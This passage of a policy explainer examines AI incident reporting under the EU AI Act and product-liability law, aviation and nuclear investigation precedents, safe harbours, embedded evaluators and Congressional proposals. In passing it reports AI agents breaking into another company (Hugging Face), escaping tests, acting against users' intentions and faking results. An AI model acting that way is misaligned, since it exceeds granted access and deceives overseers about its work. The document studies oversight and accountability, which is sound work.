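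Article 111 also keeps many older systems exempt after that date. The exemption covers every new copy of a system whose design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The Commission's guidance does not appear to be final either. The Act required it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025). Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft on the page that gives the postponed dates. The 24-hour rule for hospitals and the examples of indirect harm could therefore change.

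Each of the 27 member states also needs an authority to receive the reports, and had until August 2025 to publish that authority's contact details. The Omnibus cites delays in setting up these authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, but does not say how many countries are late. The Commission must publish a list of national contact points, which a company should check before an emergency.

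### The triage deaths under EU law

The triage assistant is almost certainly a medical device under EU law, because it assesses how urgently individual patients need treatment. The company therefore reports deaths under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which already applies, and to a different recipient than under Article 73. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights law, such as a fault that gave patients of one ethnic group lower priority.

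That regulation gives a manufacturer ten days to report a death, or two if there is a serious threat to public health, and allows an incomplete first report. If the manufacturer withdraws a faulty update for safety reasons, it must send a *field safety notice* to the hospitals that use the device. The AI Act's reporting article does not require such a warning to other operators. When a cluster of incidents affects several countries, their authorities coordinate, and the manufacturer's home country leads by default.

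The table compares deaths in early 2027 with deaths in early 2028. For 2028, it assumes the assistant is new or has changed enough to lose its exemption as an older system.

| Duty | Early 2027 | Early 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Software company: medical-device report | Within 10 days | Within 10 days |
| Software company: Article 73 report | Probably none | Only for a breach of fundamental-rights law |
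| Hospital: notice under Article 26 | None | Immediately |
| Model developer: Article 55 report, if the model has systemic risk | Within 10 days under the Code | Within 10 days under the Code |

The Omnibus therefore makes little difference to the company's duty here. It does delay the hospital's duty, which matters because the hospital is likely to see the first suspicious death. Until the hospital's duty begins, whether it must report would depend on national rules for faulty devices. The delay has a larger effect on systems that are not medical devices. For example, if software that ranks emergency calls to the fire brigade delayed crews and people died, its provider would probably have no duty to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

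Several companies might report the same deaths to different authorities. The software company would report to the medical-device authorities and the model's developer to the AI Office, possibly on different days and with different explanations. A shared reference number would let officials match their reports, as with the military's target records.

### What 480 past incidents show about reporting

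*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) compared incidents with duties in the AI Act, EU data protection law and NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk. The study started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, kept relevant cases from 2020 to 2026, and removed scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, which left 480 cases. It then used automated text analysis to search the published accounts for signs of monitoring, notification and repair.

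In 77.1% of the incidents, the researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires of providers once a system is on the market. They found no sign of a report in 82.9% of the incidents to which they applied Article 73. Someone had withdrawn or suspended the system in 57.5% of all cases, though usually in reaction to harm.

These figures do not show that companies broke the law, because Articles 72 and 73 did not apply for most of the period and news stories might not mention a confidential report to an authority. Mumtaz and colleagues make a similar distinction between a duty that nobody met and one with no public evidence either way. Their data does show how little outsiders can learn about compliance from published accounts.

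Of the 24 incidents that the organisation itself found, 21 showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 24 of the 456 that outsiders found. This is the study's most striking comparison, but it is weaker than it looks because the compliance score depended partly on how the incident was detected. Incidents caught by internal monitoring were therefore likely to score well by definition. The small number of internal discoveries is also hard to interpret, because a fault that a company finds and fixes quietly may never appear in the database.

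### How a family can get the evidence

Article 73 reports go to authorities, which must treat what they obtain as confidential, and the Act does not require anyone to share the reports with relatives. A family can complain to an authority, but a complaint does not give the family a right to the file. Article 86 entitles a person affected by certain high-risk decisions to have the deployer explain the AI's role. It does not mention relatives of someone who has died, and it depends on the postponed classification rules.

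Under the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), families can hold manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proving negligence. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that, unlike the new one, has no rules on disclosing evidence. But an older product can count as new if an update changes it substantially.

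A family can sue the company that made the triage assistant, and also the model's developer if the model was a defective component. To obtain evidence from a defendant, the family first has to give the court enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A chart showing a wrongly low score and a three-hour wait might be enough, especially if other hospitals have similar cases. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the update, complaints from hospitals and the scores each version gave the patient. The order must be necessary and proportionate, so the family cannot demand everything the defendant has.

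The company can object that some of this is a trade secret. The court must take that into account, but it can still order disclosure. It can limit who reads a document, hold part of a hearing in private or publish a redacted judgment. The family's expert could then examine the instructions given to the model without competitors seeing them.

If the defendant fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant can try to rebut this, but the family no longer has to prove a defect using evidence it cannot see. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the family establishes a defect and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult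 even after disclosure, the family may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

A family that gets the facts might still lose its case. Death from sepsis is the kind of harm the triage fault would typically cause, so the presumption would help the family at first. But the company could reply that, by the statisticians' estimate, 80% of such patients would have died anyway. Courts in different countries may disagree about whether a statistic is enough to rebut the presumption for one patient.

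A company that does not want to reveal who knew about the fault could also admit that the product was defective and contest only causation and the amount of compensation. Documents about its managers' decisions might then no longer be relevant. The presumption protects a family's claim when evidence is missing, but it does not give the family that evidence.

The directive does not apply to a hospital that merely used the assistant, and a negligence claim against the hospital depends on national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law that would have helped people obtain evidence about high-risk AI in negligence cases, including from organisations that used it, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

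Medical-device law offers another way to get evidence. If an authority has reason to believe that a device caused damage, it must, on request, help the patient or the patient's heirs obtain the manufacturer's documentation. It can decline where the courts normally handle such disclosure. It must also respect data protection and, in most cases, intellectual property.

Time may be the larger obstacle. A family has three years to sue, starting when it knew or should have known about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. But the AI Act's minimum period for keeping a high-risk system's logs is six months, and that rule does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A family that first hears about the software a year after a death could win a disclosure order for a log that the company has already deleted.

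## Proposals for an independent AI accident investigator

When an airliner crashes in the United States, a federal agency that had no part in building or approving the plane investigates the cause. No agency has that job for AI. The outsiders who studied OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face worked for six days with the company's permission. Under the EU AI Act, a provider investigates its own failures.

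GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the AI governance think tank in September 2026, recommends seven changes to reporting rules in US states and the EU:

1. Make developers report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover models in training, testing and internal use.
3. Require an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
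4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not that the agent was OpenAI's.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test *safe harbours*, rules that limit how a candid report can be used against whoever made it.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The third recommendation would change the most. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, but EU rules did not require an outside investigation or make the company share what it learned with other developers.

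The brief addresses agents that escape their limits, and the recommendations that specify who must act all specify developers. In the hypothetical triage failure, the hospitals would hold the patients' charts, so an investigator would also need power over deployers. None of the seven recommendations covers telling victims or their families.

### How the NTSB investigates

Most of these proposals borrow from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. Until 1975 it depended administratively on the Department of Transportation, which also contained the aviation regulator it had to investigate. Congress then made it fully independent. Its investigators can take wreckage and records, and can subpoena documents and witnesses.

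Investigators also need the manufacturer, whose engineers know the aircraft best. Under the *party system*, the NTSB admits companies, unions and agencies that can offer technical help. Their specialists examine the evidence in groups led by NTSB staff, and each party may submit its own conclusions. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part, and the parties do not write the Board's analysis. A party can lose its place if it publicises evidence without permission. The NTSB removed Tesla for doing so in 2018, during its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in California, although Tesla said it had already withdrawn.

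The NTSB's party system gives a likely defendant early access to evidence that the victims' families cannot see. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a review of the NTSB, warned about this conflict of interest. The conflict would be worse in an AI accident investigation, because the developer's engineers might be the only people able to run the model.

The bar on using NTSB reports in damages suits covers only the Board's analysis and its finding of probable cause. Courts can admit the investigators' factual reports, which the agency usually publishes along with interviews and test results. A family that sues still has to prove fault, but it can use evidence that government engineers collected.

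The NTSB cannot order anyone to act on its findings. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB made 33 recommendations to the FAA and judged the FAA's response to 11 of them unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). One concerned a warning system that the NTSB's chair said could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision. An AI investigator would have even less influence in the United States, where no regulator could turn its recommendations into rules for all AI systems.

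### An NTSB for AI

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommended an independent investigation agency two years before the Hugging Face breach, which revived the idea. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argued that the breach showed the need for stronger information-sharing rules. By September, Arnold and Llerena, both at the Institute for Law & AI, wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony.

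Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises the proposed limits on an independent AI accident investigator. An investigation would open only when clear triggers were met and would cover only the incident itself. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies did not face several similar inquiries at once. The agency could bring in outside experts such as METR.

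These limits address the fear that an agency would search freely through a company's files. But an inquiry confined too tightly to one incident could miss its causes. At OpenAI, the first warnings came weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Even if only a specific event can trigger an investigation, the investigator should be able to trace its causes as far back as the evidence allows.

The United States has already tried something similar for cyberattacks. The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, and in 2024 the board published a severe report on security failures at Microsoft. It had no subpoena power, and several of its members worked for technology companies. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were examining a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. It could end the board's work without a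 vote in Congress because an executive order had created the board. A board created by statute would be harder to dismantle. Lawmakers proposed a new board in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

### NASA's confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

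The FAA opened a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, began to receive the reports instead. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file them. NASA's analysts may telephone the reporter for details. They then send the identifying part of the form back to the reporter and add an anonymous version of the report to a public database.

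The FAA does not use these reports to punish the people who file them. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had a clean record for the past five years. The waiver does not apply to accidents, crimes or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

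The best-known scheme for protecting people who report problems candidly offers no protection once an accident has happened. It would protect a nurse who reports overriding a bad triage score, but not a company whose software contributed to 60 deaths.

It also protects individuals rather than companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) recommends a confidential AI scheme, modelled partly on NASA's, that would let contributors reveal their identity only to its staff. The form would allow a lot of detail but require very little. Such a scheme would help an engineer who fell outside California's narrow whistleblower protections, though an engineer on a small team may be easy to identify from the facts alone.

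American pilots complained about the 737 MAX's manuals through NASA's safety reporting system, but the aircraft kept flying until the second crash. A reporting system needs someone who reads the reports quickly and can act on them.

### The nuclear industry's peer reviews and early warnings

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, also followed a near miss elsewhere. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly cut the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and did not melt down. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn other customers, but the company had sent no warning by March 1979, when Three Mile Island's operators made the same mistake.

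That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the utilities' chief executives. The industry's insurer also takes them into account. Hoefer expects AI insurers to want incident records too, because these would show which controls reduce risk.

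The Frontier Model Forum and its information-sharing agreement give AI developers a start on such a body, but the Future of Life Institute found the details of how members use the agreement unclear. INPO had two advantages that the Forum lacks. Most utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by helping one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. A federal regulator could also close a plant whose operator ignored its peers.

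The other nuclear precedent concerns governments. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 for almost three days, and workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout by then. Five months later, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a government to immediately notify countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if a radioactive release could affect safety in another country. The first notice gives the time, location and nature of the accident, and later ones add detail. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional, and the treaty sets no penalties.

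*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) puts frontier AI in the same "security-critical" category as nuclear power, aviation and some biological research. A government could issue an international warning if a faulty AI model is also running in another country. If French hospitals found the sepsis error first, the French government would tell other governments which version to withdraw. It could do so only if hospitals and developers had already reported the error to their own governments.

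### Should near misses be compulsory to report?

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of event it covers, how close to harm the event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* differs from GovAI on whether to compel reports of near misses. It recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. The, report summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts at the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025, and the participants did not all endorse every recommendation.

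Aviation provides some evidence for the voluntary approach. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, although reporting them is mostly voluntary. But pilots generally aren't blamed for these collisions, so they have less to lose by reporting one than a developer has by reporting that its agent broke into another company.

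A compromise would make reporting compulsory for a short list of near misses, such as an agent leaving its test environment or gaining access it was not given, and voluntary for the rest. The listed events are easy to define and usually leave logs. Nurses' overrides are far more common and harder to interpret, so hospitals could pool records of them without sending each one to a government office.

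No single reporting channel is likely to catch everything. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different aviation workers, and the UN's nuclear agency runs three systems for different kinds of facility. The Future Society's report describes a problem specific to AI supply chains, where confidentiality clauses often stop the developer and the deployer from seeing each other's data. Neither can then tell whether a fault began in the model, in later training or in the surrounding software. An investigator with subpoena power could combine the two sets of records.

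### Does safe harbour buy candour?

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that developers will hold back information that increases their legal exposure unless regulation protects them. California has used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, which supports this concern. Opponents of such protection fear that a company could escape responsibility by confessing.

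Suppose a company discovers a fault that would cost it $100 million in compensation and fines if anyone found out, and that the fault has a 30% chance of coming to light if the company stays silent. Silence then costs $30 million on average, while reporting costs the full $100 million. A safe harbour would have to cut the cost of reporting by more than $70 million to make it cheaper than silence.

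| Rules | Average cost of silence | Liability a safe harbour must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of discovery, no extra penalty for concealment | $30 million | More than $70 million |
| 30% chance, $100 million penalty | $60 million | More than $40 million |
| 60% chance, $100 million penalty | $120 million | None |

Better detection and heavier penalties for concealment can therefore encourage companies to report, as legal protection does, without taking money from victims. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first failure to report would add only $300,000 to the average cost of staying silent in this example. The calculation leaves out reputation and conscience, which can make a company more or less likely to report.

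Organisations also fail to report problems for reasons other than liability. Boeing hid the change to MCAS before anyone had died, to avoid expensive pilot training. The inspector general of the US health department reported in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) that hospitals' own systems had recorded only 14% of the harmful events that reviewers found among Medicare patients. Staff had not recognised 62% of the events as something to report. A clearer list of reportable events might have fixed that, but legal protection would not have.

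Aviation suggests that protection makes individuals more candid. Pilots avoided the FAA's reporting scheme but later used NASA's, although NASA's independence may have mattered as much as the waiver of penalties. There is less evidence that protection makes companies more candid. A company can hire lawyers to decide what its report must contain, and may disclose just enough to qualify for protection.

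Who gains from the protection therefore depends on its details. IAPS's wording would protect companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". The only defensible reading is the narrow one, which stops a plaintiff from using the report itself. The phrase could also be read broadly enough to cancel a family's claim because the company had reported the fault that killed their relative.

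A fair rule would keep the company's analysis out of damages suits, as the law does for the NTSB's analysis, but leave the logs, dates and test results open to the families. Regulators could reduce fines, but never compensation, for a prompt and complete report. A company that left out an important fact it knew would lose the protection. Cruise would have lost it because its crash report omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

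GovAI's recommendation to pilot safe harbours is sensible given how little is known. A pilot could at first cover only near misses, which leave no victims to compensate. Auditors could then check a sample of company logs to see whether the companies were reporting a larger share of events to the regulator than before.

### Secrets, security and staff

Companies may object that an investigator would expose trade secrets, such as training methods or the instructions behind a product. US law already allows the NTSB to publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, but the agency must normally notify the company and hear its objections first. An AI investigator could follow the same rule. Most findings that matter to families, such as when staff first saw a warning, would embarrass the company but reveal no trade secrets.

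Security is a stronger objection. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a July 2026 proposal that would make companies preserve model weights and activity records for investigators. A government archive of weights from dangerous models would attract spy agencies. The investigator could instead seal a copy on the developer's secure computers and work there. That would make it more dependent on the company, so someone independent should verify that the sealed copy is the model that failed. The investigator could also withhold attack methods until the affected companies had repaired their systems.

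The hardest objection is the difficulty of finding expert staff. The Future Society's report notes that disclosure rules assume regulators can interpret what they receive, but regulators rarely can. Private developers also pay far more than the government. Borrowing engineers through a party system and contracting with outside evaluators would help, but both groups may depend on the companies they investigate.

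The agency would also have to choose which incidents to investigate fully. METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If ten people spent six months on each, the work would take 220 person-years, more than half of what the NTSB's roughly 400 employees work in a year. Four full investigations a year would need about 20 people, which is feasible if the agency screens the other cases quickly. Each investigation would get about 70 times as much labour as the three visitors to OpenAI could provide in six days.

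### How organisations respond now

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, each represented by one news article. They used a language model to extract the responses each article described, and classified 6,893 of the entries. An existing list of ways to reduce AI risk did not cover everything they found, so they added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial.

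| Database | Responses labelled | Share in the four added categories |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 4,218 | 36.9% |
| AIAAIC | 4,500 | 37.1% |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | 15,276 | 41.9% |

Between 76.9% and 80.5% of the classified entries in each database contained at least one of the added responses. Denial of responsibility is only part of one of the four categories, and the count also includes action by regulators, courts and other outsiders, so this does not mean that most organisations denied responsibility.

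The researchers argue that denial protects a company's reputation and can also delay the information regulators need to stop the harm. Their data cannot show how often this happens or whether any response worked. A company that only announced a repair would receive the same label as one that completed it. To tell them apart, someone would have to return later and test the repair, which is the purpose of GovAI's seventh recommendation.

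### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

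| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Company's agreement | Company's agreement | Federal law |
| Scope | Employee-like access for six people | A separate agreed scope for each organisation | Whatever bears on the accident |
| Company's control over publication | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays | May comment and submit its own conclusions |

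These arrangements improve on the summer's six-day visit. An evaluator who already knows the company's systems can start on the day of a failure, before routine deletion removes the logs. METR appears to have broader access at Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI, where each organisation must keep to its agreed scope. If other developers were running agents with the same fault, a delay in publication could matter more than a redaction.

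Anthropic compares its METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right because a bank, unlike Anthropic, is legally required to keep its examiners. Bank examiners' reports are also usually confidential, whereas METR can publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency covers only what companies allow, and that audits must be compulsory and independent.

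Even if embedded evaluators were compulsory, they would not replace an accident investigator. If they had worked beside a team for months and missed the warning signs, their own work would be part of the inquiry. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to avoid a similar conflict of interest. METR itself wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be allowed to run the models and analyse their training data.

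### Proposals in Congress

*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes that Congress require embedded reviewers immediately while a bipartisan commission, like the 9/11 Commission, works out the government's wider role. StateScoop reports that Utah is considering a smaller step, a framework under which companies in the state's AI testing programme would pledge to publish investigation findings, much as the NTSB does.

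*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in early December House Democrats were planning investigations and new rules for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Two Democrats and a Republican had already outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require developers to report incidents and would let states pass stronger rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes outside checks on developers' work and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but does not mention a body to investigate accidents.
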